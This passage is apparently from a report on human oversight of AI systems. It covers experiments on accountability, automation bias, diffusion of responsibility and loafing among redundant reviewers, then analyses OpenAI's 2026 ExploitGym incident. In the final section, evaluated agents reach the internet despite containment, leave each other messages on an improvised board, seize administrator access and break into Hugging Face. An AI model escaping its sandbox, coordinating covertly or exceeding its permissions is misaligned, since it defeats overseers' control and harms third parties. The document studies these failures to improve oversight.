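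Accountability can also make people defend an earlier choice. If the engineer in the Friday night case lets the run continue, then stops it after a second alert on Saturday, she will have to explain why she didn't stop it on Friday. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. The engineer might therefore assess the second alert more accurately if nobody had asked her to account for her response to the first.

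A reviewer can also protect herself by refusing everything. Tetlock and Mellers list indiscriminate risk aversion among the documented effects of accountability. An extension of the reading model shows when this would pay. As before, 1% of requests are unsafe, and reading takes one minute and catches 80% of the unsafe ones. Suppose the penalty for approving an unsafe request is 500 minutes and certain, and that a reviewer who reads never refuses a safe request. Her expected cost per request then depends on what happens when she refuses a safe one:

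| What she does | If refusing a safe request costs her 1 minute | If it costs her 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approves unread | 5.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| Reads, then decides | 2.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Refuses unread | 1.0 minute | 19.8 minutes |

If a reviewer loses almost nothing by refusing requests needlessly, she does best by refusing every request unread. Her catch rate would be 100%, but she would achieve it without looking for any danger. Once each needless refusal takes up 20 minutes of her time, she does best by reading the requests.

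Reviewers at AI companies probably seldom refuse everything, because a needless refusal delays a product or a colleague's experiment. A developer who needlessly refuses her own agent's commands wastes her own time. An outside reviewer seems more likely to refuse everything, because they would share the blame for a disaster but not the losses from a delay.

### Accountability and automation bias

Other experiments tested whether accountability makes people check a machine more carefully. They measured both forms of automation bias: omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the machine failed to report, and commission errors, in which people follow the machine's wrong advice.

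*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how often people make these errors when experimenters don't manipulate their accountability. Eighty students took part in a simulated flight. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

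The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, whereas students without one missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

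The students followed the aid even though they believed, on average, that it announced only about 81% of events. It actually announced 94%. The aid helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces omission and commission errors in people monitoring an automated system. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of both errors than participants who did not have to answer for their work. This is the most direct experimental support for the claim that accountability makes people check a machine more carefully. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported a similar benefit in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation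 bias*.

Accountability could reduce errors and still leave many. If it had halved the commission errors in the NASA report, the students would still have followed the wrong advice about two times in six. The effect also depends on what people are held accountable for. A supervisor who asks only how quickly a reviewer cleared her queue gives her a reason to approve more requests without reading them.

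These experiments have an important weakness as evidence about absent supervisors. According to Wilkins, the researchers in the earlier studies acted as authority figures and were present during the sessions. The participants may have checked the machine because they expected to have to justify themselves, because an authority figure was nearby, or both.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Accountability imposed by the experimenters did not significantly change the pilots' performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

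One explanation is that professional pilots already feel accountable, so an experimenter's instructions add little. But feeling accountable may not have caused the pilots to check their instruments. The researchers found the link only in a later analysis, and a conscientious pilot would probably both feel accountable and check her instruments. AI safety staff may resemble the pilots more than the students, since many of them also have their own professional standards. If so, a company might gain very little by making them sign more forms.

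Wilkins tried to create accountability without an authority figure. Forty people ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while a computer agent ran another. They could lend the agent doctors, nurses and surgeons. Half of them had read that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The others believed that a broken hard drive was preventing the computer from recording data. The researcher posed as an assistant who knew little about the study.

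Participants who expected an interview shared staff with the agent 13.9 times on average, compared with 9.25 times for those who didn't. The agent treated about five more patients as a result, but the participants treated three fewer. The two hospitals' combined total was 137.6 patients with the interview and 135.8 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An absent questioner can therefore change what people do, but it is less clear that the participants worked any better. They may have shared more staff because they thought an interviewer would approve of cooperation, which would be another case of pleasing the audience. The groups also differed in more than accountability, because one of them believed that no record would exist. And the game had no unsafe cases to refuse, so it can't be used to measure how often people catch them.

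Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with current AI agents. A wrong command from a coding agent is harder to recognise than a gauge in its red zone, and the agent can give a persuasive explanation for the command. Accountability might reduce errors less there, because a reviewer who tries harder may still lack the knowledge to catch them.

### The moral crumple zone

That lack of knowledge is the basis of an objection to making reviewers accountable at all. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even though they had little control over the machine, and so protect the technology's reputation. A column in The Observer gives the examples of the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of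 an Air France flight and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car.

Elish's concept concerns who gets blamed. It becomes an objection to accountable reviewers if we add a claim about prevention:

1. A reviewer can prevent harm only if she has the power to stop it and enough information to know when she should.
2. Some reviewers of AI systems lack the power or the information.
3. If the system causes harm, people will blame the reviewer anyway.
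4. The threat of blame cannot lead someone to prevent a harm that she has no means of preventing.

Therefore, a company that makes such a reviewer accountable gains a scapegoat and no additional safety.

The first premise is hard to dispute. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) require even more of an effective overseer. Besides the power to change what happens and enough knowledge of the situation, she needs control over her own actions and the intention to reduce the risk. They also exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work.

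Some permission prompts give the reviewer too little information to make a decision. A developer who sees only "python3 setup.py" can refuse the command but doesn't know whether she should. Someone who signs off a launch may instead have a thorough risk file but find it hard to refuse because the chief executive has already announced the date.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Elish draws on well-known accidents, which may have attracted attention partly because the blame seemed unfair. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports a different pattern in a survey by TRADESAFE, a supplier of safety equipment. TRADESAFE told 514 American workers about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. Each worker was randomly assigned a version in which a person had written the procedure, an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or an AI had drafted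 it without any review. Of the workers told that the unreviewed draft had led to a serious injury, 56% blamed the company's leadership or its safety department, while 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document.

The survey does not refute Elish's argument. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in workplace safety, and workers may be more sympathetic to an employee than courts, journalists or managers would be. The fictional employee in the survey also had not approved the document. Among respondents who read that someone had reviewed the AI's draft, only 39% blamed leadership or the safety department, so a signature may reduce the blame placed on the company's leaders.

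The fourth premise follows from the reading model if the reviewer can only read and approve. If careful reading would catch no faults, d is zero, and even a huge penalty adds nothing to the benefit of reading. But if the reviewer can also refuse, accountability could help her get the information she lacks. Fear of blame might lead the developer to refuse to approve the script until the agent shows her what it contains.

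The objection is therefore strong only when a reviewer can neither refuse approval nor get better information. This gives a company a reason to let her do at least one of these before holding her responsible for the decision.

### The drone experiment

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how restricting people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each situation, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system had blocked up to five of the actions as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from.

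The correct action was available in the first nine situations, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. The participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. Participants in all groups rejected every action in only about 2% of cases.

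This supports part of the crumple zone argument. A company that expects accountability to work by making reviewers feel responsible will probably be disappointed if the reviewers can only confirm what a machine has chosen. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings had raised a similar concern about software that weakens its users' sense of responsibility, especially in military systems.

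The experiment also suggests that people can feel responsible without having any power to prevent harm. In the final situation, no participant could save the drone, but those with six options felt more responsible than those with one. A badly designed approval screen might have the same effect if it offers the reviewer several buttons but none that can prevent the harm.

But there is another explanation. Participants with several options could crash the drone in the first nine situations by choosing badly, while those with one option avoided a crash by accepting that option. The first group may have felt more responsible for the last crash because they had caused earlier ones, or they may have been thinking of those earlier crashes when they answered.

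Faas and colleagues asked all participants to explain each decision, so they did not test the effect of accountability. Feeling responsible is also different from checking carefully. Participants with only one option made the most accurate decisions and felt the least responsible, because the AI had already removed the wrong answers. The participants' ratings don't show whom an employer or a court would blame, so the experiment did not test the third premise.

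### What a supervisor's absence removes

When a supervisor is absent, a reviewer may have no audience, or she may decide without expecting to be questioned. The Friday night case shows why these losses differ.

When the supervisor is on a plane, the engineer still knows before deciding that he will read her note. If he usually asks how she reached a decision, most of the useful accountability remains while he is away. His absence might even help a little, because she has to prepare for objections she can't predict. If he were in the room, he might say that the alert looked false to him, and she would be tempted to agree.

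A reviewer whose supervisor always answers with a thumbs-up has no questions to prepare for. The supervisor could change that by asking her to explain a few of her decisions, including some that caused no trouble.

A company can also question its reviewers attentively but too late. Suppose nobody asks reviewers about their approvals for months, and then a new head of safety announces that she will examine all the decisions from the last quarter. Her questions cannot make those decisions more careful. The reviewers have already committed themselves, so they will probably look for reasons why they were right. The announcement could still improve their next decisions if they expect her to ask again.

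When the procedure names only "safety leadership", the engineer has no particular person to answer to and isn't told before she decides that she will have to justify her decision. If someone questions her after an escape attempt, she will already have a decision to defend, and the questioner will know how it turned out and may be looking for someone to blame. If she lacked the information to recognise the attempt, she will also be in the position Elish describes, where a person is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

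## What happens when several people share the approval

When the engineer in the Friday night case cannot find anyone from "safety leadership", she asks a channel with forty members. Companies do something similar when they require two signatures or send a launch to a committee, hoping one person will notice what another missed. But each person may do less because the others are there.

### Diffusion, loafing and many hands

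Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to feel less responsible for acting when others could also act. Suppose an alert about a training run reaches six engineers at three in the morning. Each sees it, assumes one of the others has opened the log, and goes back to sleep.

Social loafing means putting less effort into a joint product than into the same work done alone. Two reviewers who write one report on a model's risks may both know the job is theirs and both do some of it, but each reads the evidence less closely than she would if she were writing the report alone.

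The problem of many hands, a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, arises after a harm, when so many people contributed to the decision behind it that it would be unfair to blame any one of them. For example, one team tests a model without web access, another team tests the web tools with an older model, and an executive approves the launch because both reports look good. If the new model then uses the web tools to break into a server, everyone will have done a reasonable job of their own part, but nobody was assigned to test the new model with the web tools.

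The problem of many hands, in which nobody is held responsible for a shared failure, can arise even when everybody worked hard. It differs from Elish's moral crumple zone, in which one person takes blame that belongs to others. When nobody is held responsible, later approvals could become less careful, since people who have seen this happen have less reason to expect questions about their own decisions.

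### The seizure experiment

The classic test of diffusion of responsibility concerned a medical emergency, so it applies to AI approvals only by analogy. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) invited students at New York University to discuss college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a room, and the other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn, he began to stammer, called for help and choked.

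Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not ask the other listeners what they were doing. The researchers varied how many other listeners she thought there were.

| Other listeners | Students | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

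The voice cut out after 125 seconds. Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who believed four others were listening did.

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the man was all right when he came in, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané think these students were still hesitating and had not decided against helping. Students in the larger groups said they had known about the other listeners but that this had made no difference to them. A company therefore might not learn much by asking its reviewers whether they rely on one another.

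Darley and Latané had the experimenter tell everyone that he would not listen to the discussion, which removed the person who would obviously have been responsible. The situation therefore resembles the version of the Friday case in which nobody is in charge. However, he was absent for every group, so the results show the effect of adding peers, not of his absence.

The man with the seizure needs only one person to act. If each of n listeners reports with probability P and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports is:

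1 − (1 − P)^n

By the time the voice cut out, the chance that at least one listener had responded was 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra listeners almost exactly made up for each one being less likely to respond. But larger groups responded more slowly. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had responded about half the time, and nobody in the largest groups had. Such a delay matters little to a committee with a week to read a risk report, but it could matter a great deal to a team with half an hour to rule on an alert.

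Research on real conflicts gives a more hopeful picture of bystanders. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander did something to help in about nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present.

The footage is consistent with the seizure experiment, because a crowd can contain a helper even if each member is less likely to help than a lone witness. People on a street can also see the fight and one another, while the students could only hear a voice. A work channel is more like the intercom. Its members can't see whether anyone has opened the log, and a blocked network connection looks much less alarming than a fight. Barron and Yechiam (2002) found that email requests for help drew longer and more useful replies when sent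 to one person than when sent to several at once.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In the volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed in the 1980s, diffusion of responsibility follows from ordinary self-interest, even when no one is confused or of bad character.

Suppose n reviewers receive the same alert, and only one of them needs to check it. Each reviewer who checks loses c. If at least one checks, every reviewer gains b, which is larger than c. They all decide whether to check at the same time, without talking to each other.

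A sole reviewer gains b − c by checking and nothing by abstaining, so she always checks. A reviewer with colleagues might get b for free. If each colleague abstains with probability p, all n − 1 of them abstain with probability p^(n−1), so her expected gains are:

- from checking: b − c
- from abstaining: b × (1 − p^(n−1))

If checking were better, all the reviewers would check, and any one of them could then safely stop. If abstaining were better, nobody would check, and any one of them would gain by starting. When all reviewers behave alike, the situation is therefore stable only if both choices are equally good:

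p^(n−1) = c/b, so p = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The alert goes unread if all n reviewers abstain, which happens with probability p^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

| Reviewers | Each one abstains, if c/b is 0.1 | Nobody checks, if c/b is 0.1 | Nobody checks, if c/b is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% | 42% |
| 40 | 94% | 9.4% | 49% |

If the effort of checking an alert were a tenth of the benefit, a forty-member channel would leave about one alert in eleven unread. On average, 2.3 members would check each alert, compared with 1.8 in a two-member channel. But because members can't coordinate, several would sometimes read the same log, and at other times nobody would.

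The last column applies to a reviewer from the reading model, for whom a check takes one minute and is worth 2.0 minutes. She reads every request when she works alone, but if she shared the approval with one colleague like herself, neither of them would read a quarter of the requests.

That calculation assumes each reviewer takes the full blame for a missed fault. If three reviewers divided the blame equally, a check would be worth only 0.67 minutes to each of them, less than the minute it takes. None of them would read anything, even if she knew the others weren't reading either, so sharing the blame can do more damage than sharing the task.

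The model has other assumptions that real reviewers may not meet: everyone has the same burden and benefit, a check always works, nobody can see what the others are doing, and all reviewers behave alike. If reviewers can behave differently, there are other stable outcomes in which one particular person always checks and the rest never do. A rota or a single named approver may help a group reach one of these outcomes.

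The seizure experiment only partly fits the model. Individual students were less likely to act when they had company, as the model predicts, but the chance that somebody had acted by the time the voice cut out barely depended on group size. The model is probably more useful for explaining how a shared duty can fail than for predicting how often it will.

### Loafing on a joint result

In the volunteer's dilemma, each reviewer either checks or abstains. When two people have to sign, both will usually open the file, but each may read it less carefully.

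Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) showed that people make less effort when they think others are sharing the task. They asked blindfolded students wearing headphones to shout as loudly as they could. Students shouted at 82% of the intensity they reached alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and at 74% when they believed five others were. Their partners were not actually shouting, so poor coordination could not explain the drop.

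Karau and Williams (1993) combined 78 studies of social loafing and examined what changes it. They concluded that loafing is "moderate in magnitude" and occurs across many tasks and groups of people, according to Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology*. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the main conditions that affect loafing. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when their partner performs well and when their work duplicates that of others. They loaf less when they care about the task or value the group.

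A team's size and the distance between its members may also matter. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment by Alnuaimi and colleagues in which 140 people in 32 teams brainstormed using software. Diffusion of responsibility was one reason members of larger and more scattered teams loafed.

Requiring a second signature on a risk file creates several of the conditions for social loafing. The second reviewer reads what a competent colleague has already read, and the record may not show which of them found a problem. Concern about the danger reduces loafing, and people who chose to work on AI safety may be more concerned than the students in the shouting experiments were.

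People also adjust their effort to their partner's. Simply Psychology reports research by Kerr, who found that people sharply reduced their own effort when they thought their partner was able but lazy. But people sometimes work harder to make up for a partner who performs badly. An engineer who knows that her co-signer approves everything might review less carefully because she resents doing the work of two, or more carefully because she realises that catching a problem now depends on her.

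### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of unsafe requests. If a second reviewer is just as good, the two make mistakes independently, and either can stop a request, only 4% of unsafe requests (0.2 × 0.2) get past both.

If two reviewers each relax to a catch rate of 60% because the other is there, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of problems. That is still better than the 20% one careful reviewer misses, but the company pays for two people and gets only a quarter of the improvement it expected. The pair becomes worse than one careful reviewer when each catches less than about 55%, the point below which (1 − x)² is greater than 0.2, where x is the catch rate of each.

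Adding a second reviewer makes an approval less safe only if it makes the first reviewer less careful. If the first stayed just as careful and the second approved everything unread, the pair would miss the same 20% as the first reviewer alone.

More reviewers could make that worse. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Two or three people then do better than one, but larger groups eventually do worse. The same pattern appears if reviewers start at 80% and lose 15 percentage points for each colleague:

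| Reviewers | Catch rate of each | Unsafe requests that all of them miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 65% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 35% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 32.8% |

The loss per colleague is an invented figure, and real reviewers are unlikely to keep relaxing at the same rate as more colleagues join. In the shouting experiment, each person's effort fell by 18 percentage points with the first partner and by only another 8 with the next four combined.

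The assumption that mistakes are unrelated may matter more than loafing. Suppose that of 100 unsafe requests, 80 are easy to recognise and 20 are hard, and that each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. Even if neither loafed, two such reviewers would together miss about 13 requests, nearly all of them hard, instead of the 4 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The results of Anthropic's tester study pointed to a similar overlap between the testers' mistakes and the classifier's.

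A second reviewer also adds false refusals. If each refuses 2% of safe requests, as Ruth did, two working independently would refuse about 4%. If a company instead goes ahead unless both reviewers refuse, two careful reviewers would stop only 64% of unsafe requests, fewer than either would stop alone.

### Two people watching the same automation

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, measured how much people relax when they monitor an automated system together. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, operated a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. While doing two other tasks, they watched a program that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers and proposed a response. They could verify each diagnosis by opening two sets of raw data.

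Half the participants were solely responsible for this monitoring. The others believed that a partner at a neighbouring workstation was monitoring the same diagnoses and that only their team result would count.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.3 |
| Person working with a partner | 84.6 |
| Two partners combined | 125.0 |

People with a partner checked about a quarter fewer diagnoses than people working alone. They also checked slightly less over time, while people working alone checked slightly more. Two partners together checked more than one person alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

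The researchers conclude that loafing can cancel most of the benefit of a second person. That goes a little beyond the data, since such a small experiment could easily miss a real advantage. Taken at face value, the results favor pairs, who left 13% of diagnoses unchecked, compared with 22% for people working alone. The program made no mistakes during the session, so the experiment measured how often people checked diagnoses but not how often they caught errors.

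Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested how well people catch errors and added a condition directly relevant to absent supervisors. In two experiments, some participants monitored an automated system alone. Others had a partner and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team. A third group had a partner but expected individual feedback afterwards.

Participants who expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer of the system's failures than those working alone. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, the teams did no better than one person. Participants who expected individual feedback, however, checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, so two of them together did better than one person.

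Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had already reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013) that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing. Together, these findings are some of the best experimental evidence that people who oversee a machine work harder when they expect someone to look at their individual results. The evidence is indirect because the participants only expected feedback and did not have to justify anything to a supervisor.

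A company would also find it harder to give such feedback. The researchers knew when their system had failed, whereas a company would usually have to plant faults to know what its reviewers had missed.

### Two inspectors in a row

Approvals often pass from one reviewer to the next, which gives the second reviewer a reason to read less even if she is fully accountable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and the first reviewer refuses 8 of them. Only 2 of the roughly 990 requests that reach the second reviewer are unsafe. If she spends a minute reading each request and catches 80% of the unsafe ones, each catch takes her about 620 minutes, compared with 125 if she had reviewed the requests first.

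Experiments on successive checks have produced mixed results. Cymek's 2024 paper describes one by Conte and Jacobs, in which people checked a document after someone else had reviewed it. The second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not if the first had been less reliable.

The paper also summarises two experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022), set in a simulated chemical plant. Second inspectors checked much less when they could see the verdicts of a reliable first inspector, but worked as hard as people on their own when they could not see any verdicts. In both experiments, teams still found more faults than one person.

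The new experiments in the 2024 paper give the strongest support for using two people. Participants searched 320 noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in only one image in ten. About 60 people took part in each experiment, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair.

When partners could not see each other's marks, Cymek found no sign of loafing. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs found 71%, slightly more than would be expected from two independent people who each find 40%. Pairs also made more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the whole session compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

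In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. A script placed the marks correctly for the first three quarters of the session, then stopped placing them. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, and pairs found roughly twice as many as one person.

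Second inspectors therefore worked less than first inspectors, but not clearly less than they would have working alone. First inspectors may have worked harder than people working alone because someone would see their marks, though the difference in time spent just missed statistical significance.

Cymek suggests that people loafed less here because they had only one task. In the chemical plant they had other work to do, and checking less gave them more time for it. If that is right, a reviewer with only one risk file to read is less likely to lean on her colleague than an engineer who approves commands while writing her own code. A colleague also helps more when each reviewer misses a lot, as these inspectors did, because someone who finds only 40% of targets leaves many for a second person to find.

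Results from real workplaces are less encouraging. Some studies of mammography found that a second radiologist slightly increased the number of cancers detected, while others found no increase or many false alarms. The few studies of double-checking in dangerous industries have not shown that two people find more errors than one. They seldom measured effort, so it is hard to know whether loafing is the reason.

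### Inspecting after a robot

The first inspector can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and participants had to move a small window over each one to see it clearly. This let the software record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

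Half of the students worked alone. The others believed they were on a team with Panda, an industrial robot arm that had inspected the boards first and marked the defects in red. They had seen the robot at work and could hear it behind a partition, but it did not actually inspect the boards. The red marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the session but missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last quarter.

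Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects. Those who inspected after the robot found 3.3, which means they missed about twice as many. Yet both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area, and said that they had worked hard and felt responsible.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's teammates kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it showed. Neither an observer nor a record of reading time would have detected this drop in attention.

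The evidence for the difference itself is modest. It rests on five defects and 42 people, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would probably have given a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Social loafing is only one possible explanation. Students working alone had been finding defects throughout the session, while the robot's teammates had seen 240 boards without an unmarked defect. The teammates may have missed the later ones because unmarked defects had become rare, since people also miss rare targets in other visual searches. They may also have trusted the robot because it had been right every time.

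The human and the robot together still did better than a person alone, although reduced attention lost some of the benefit of having a person there. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If participants left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the remaining five, the team caught about 98%, whereas people working alone found about 80%.

### Whether an AI reviewer is a colleague to lean on

Companies increasingly have an AI model examine a change or a command before a person decides whether to approve it. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* that people may follow a machine's recommendations because they are reluctant to think them through. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

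A reviewer with a human colleague has at least two reasons to do less, since the colleague can share the blame and may make the reviewer's own work redundant. Reviewers may feel that an AI model shares the blame too, even though it can't lose its job or explain itself to a board. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, Greek teachers who regarded the AI as accountable tended to leave its harsh grades unchanged. An engineer could similarly tell her supervisor that the classifier had found nothing.

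Redundancy can lead a reviewer to stop reading even if the other check is a classifier she doesn't think of as a colleague. If 1% of commands are unsafe and a classifier blocks 89% of those, as Anthropic's did in its test, only about 0.11% of the commands that pass it are unsafe. A reviewer who catches 80% of these would have to read for about 1,100 minutes per catch. She would probably catch fewer if her mistakes overlapped with the classifier's.

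It is less certain that social loafing happens with machines. Before the circuit-board study, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags alone, with a human partner or with a robot. They tended to report the least effort with the robot, but they filled just as many bags. Cymek and colleagues used a physical robot because they expected loafing to be strongest with a machine that people could see and hear, and they left AI without a body to future research. A classifier that works silently in the background might have a weaker effect, but a model that presents its findings in fluent prose could seem more like a colleague than a robot arm behind a partition does.

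The effect may also be larger at work than in a laboratory, where people know that someone is studying them. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* predicts, but does not show, a much greater loss of motivation in long shifts of routine work with little monitoring or feedback. A night of permission prompts fits that description fairly well.

The cause of a decline in human review is difficult to find in practice. At the software firm He and colleagues studied, human review became rarer as AI reviews spread. Developers may have relied on the AI reviewers, but each person's reviewing load also doubled, and that alone could have produced the decline.

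An experiment could distinguish relying on a colleague from trusting an AI. Every reviewer would see the same first verdicts, including a few mistakes, but half would believe a colleague wrote them and half would believe an AI did. The experimenter would promise individual feedback to half of each group. If the promise raised the share of mistakes caught equally in both groups, it would work as well for reviewers who rely on an AI as for those who rely on a person. If it helped only those who thought they were following a colleague, a supervisor who asked each reviewer about their own decisions might do little to correct their trust in the AI.

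## Approvals at AI companies when the responsible people were absent or not informed

Researchers know who supervised whom in their own experiments, but outsiders rarely know this about an AI company. A few incidents have made some of these companies' internal decisions public. For each incident, we can ask who could approve or stop the activity, who knew what, who was absent, and whether anyone reviewed it carelessly. The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because careful people also make decisions that end badly.

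### OpenAI's evaluations before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the main staff decisions.

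| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | Responders traced a suspicious network scan to ExploitGym, whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 and 6 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it with fixes |
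| 7 July | OpenAI reports no new warning | Cyber evaluations resumed |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and stopped the evaluation.

OpenAI doesn't say which team noticed the internet access in May or whether that team told anyone. The first messages on the board came from agents in training runs, so the team may have had nothing to do with ExploitGym. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats the company as having known in May that the agents were exploiting a flaw, but OpenAI says only that one team saw instances of forbidden access. That team may not have understood the cause, and its managers may never have heard about it.

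On 27 June, the on-call staff investigated the alert, found the evaluation behind it and discovered the message board. But they seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access the day before, which responders discovered only on 5 July. Another hour of searching might have revealed it, or the evidence may have been hard to find.

It is also unclear who decided to continue the run. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required. If they were advising someone else, that person approved the continuation, and OpenAI doesn't say who it was or whether they asked any questions.

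More senior people were involved by 5 July, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI does not name the person who approved the restart on 7 July, so we don't know whether it was one of these leaders.

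The leaders were at work and dealing with the incident, but they lacked information that other employees had. This differs from the three kinds of absence described for the Friday night case. A supervisor who doesn't know about the decision of 27 June can't ask about it.

### Missing information and unclear authority

Missing information explains the restart better than it explains the June decision. Engineers had repaired the weaknesses they had found, and the agents then exploited a different one that nobody at OpenAI knew about. A leader whose file showed a compromised service and a list of repairs had some reason to think the problem was solved. The file did not mention that agents in separate runs had been leaving each other messages for weeks. If she had known this, she might have asked whether they would look for another way out.

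But leaders may lack information because they didn't make the effort to get it. A leader who expected to defend the restart might have asked for every recent alert involving the same service, and she might have learned about the message board from the June on-call notes. We would need to know what the leaders asked for before blaming poor communication alone.

After the incident, OpenAI promised to clarify who decides whether to pause or restore an activity, and to specify which teams must take part in a response. This suggests that unclear authority may also have contributed, though companies sometimes rewrite rules that were already clear.

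Unclear authority could have weakened the June decision even if no one was lazy. If the on-call staff believed they were only giving a technical opinion, and the person running the evaluation believed the experts had decided, each would have relied on the other to weigh the danger. The Friday engineer whose colleagues reply that the alert "looks fine" is in a similar position. OpenAI doesn't report such a misunderstanding, but its description of the June decision is compatible with one.

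According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The responders in June found a sign and judged that it did not justify stopping the run, whereas the leaders in July made their decision without knowing about it. A supervisor who asks searching questions could help with the June failure, but someone would have to tell them what happened before they could help with the July one.

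### What the staff could have known in June

People now read about the June alert knowing that a break-in followed. OpenAI acknowledges this, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Next Web went further in its headline, claiming that those signals could have prevented the breach.

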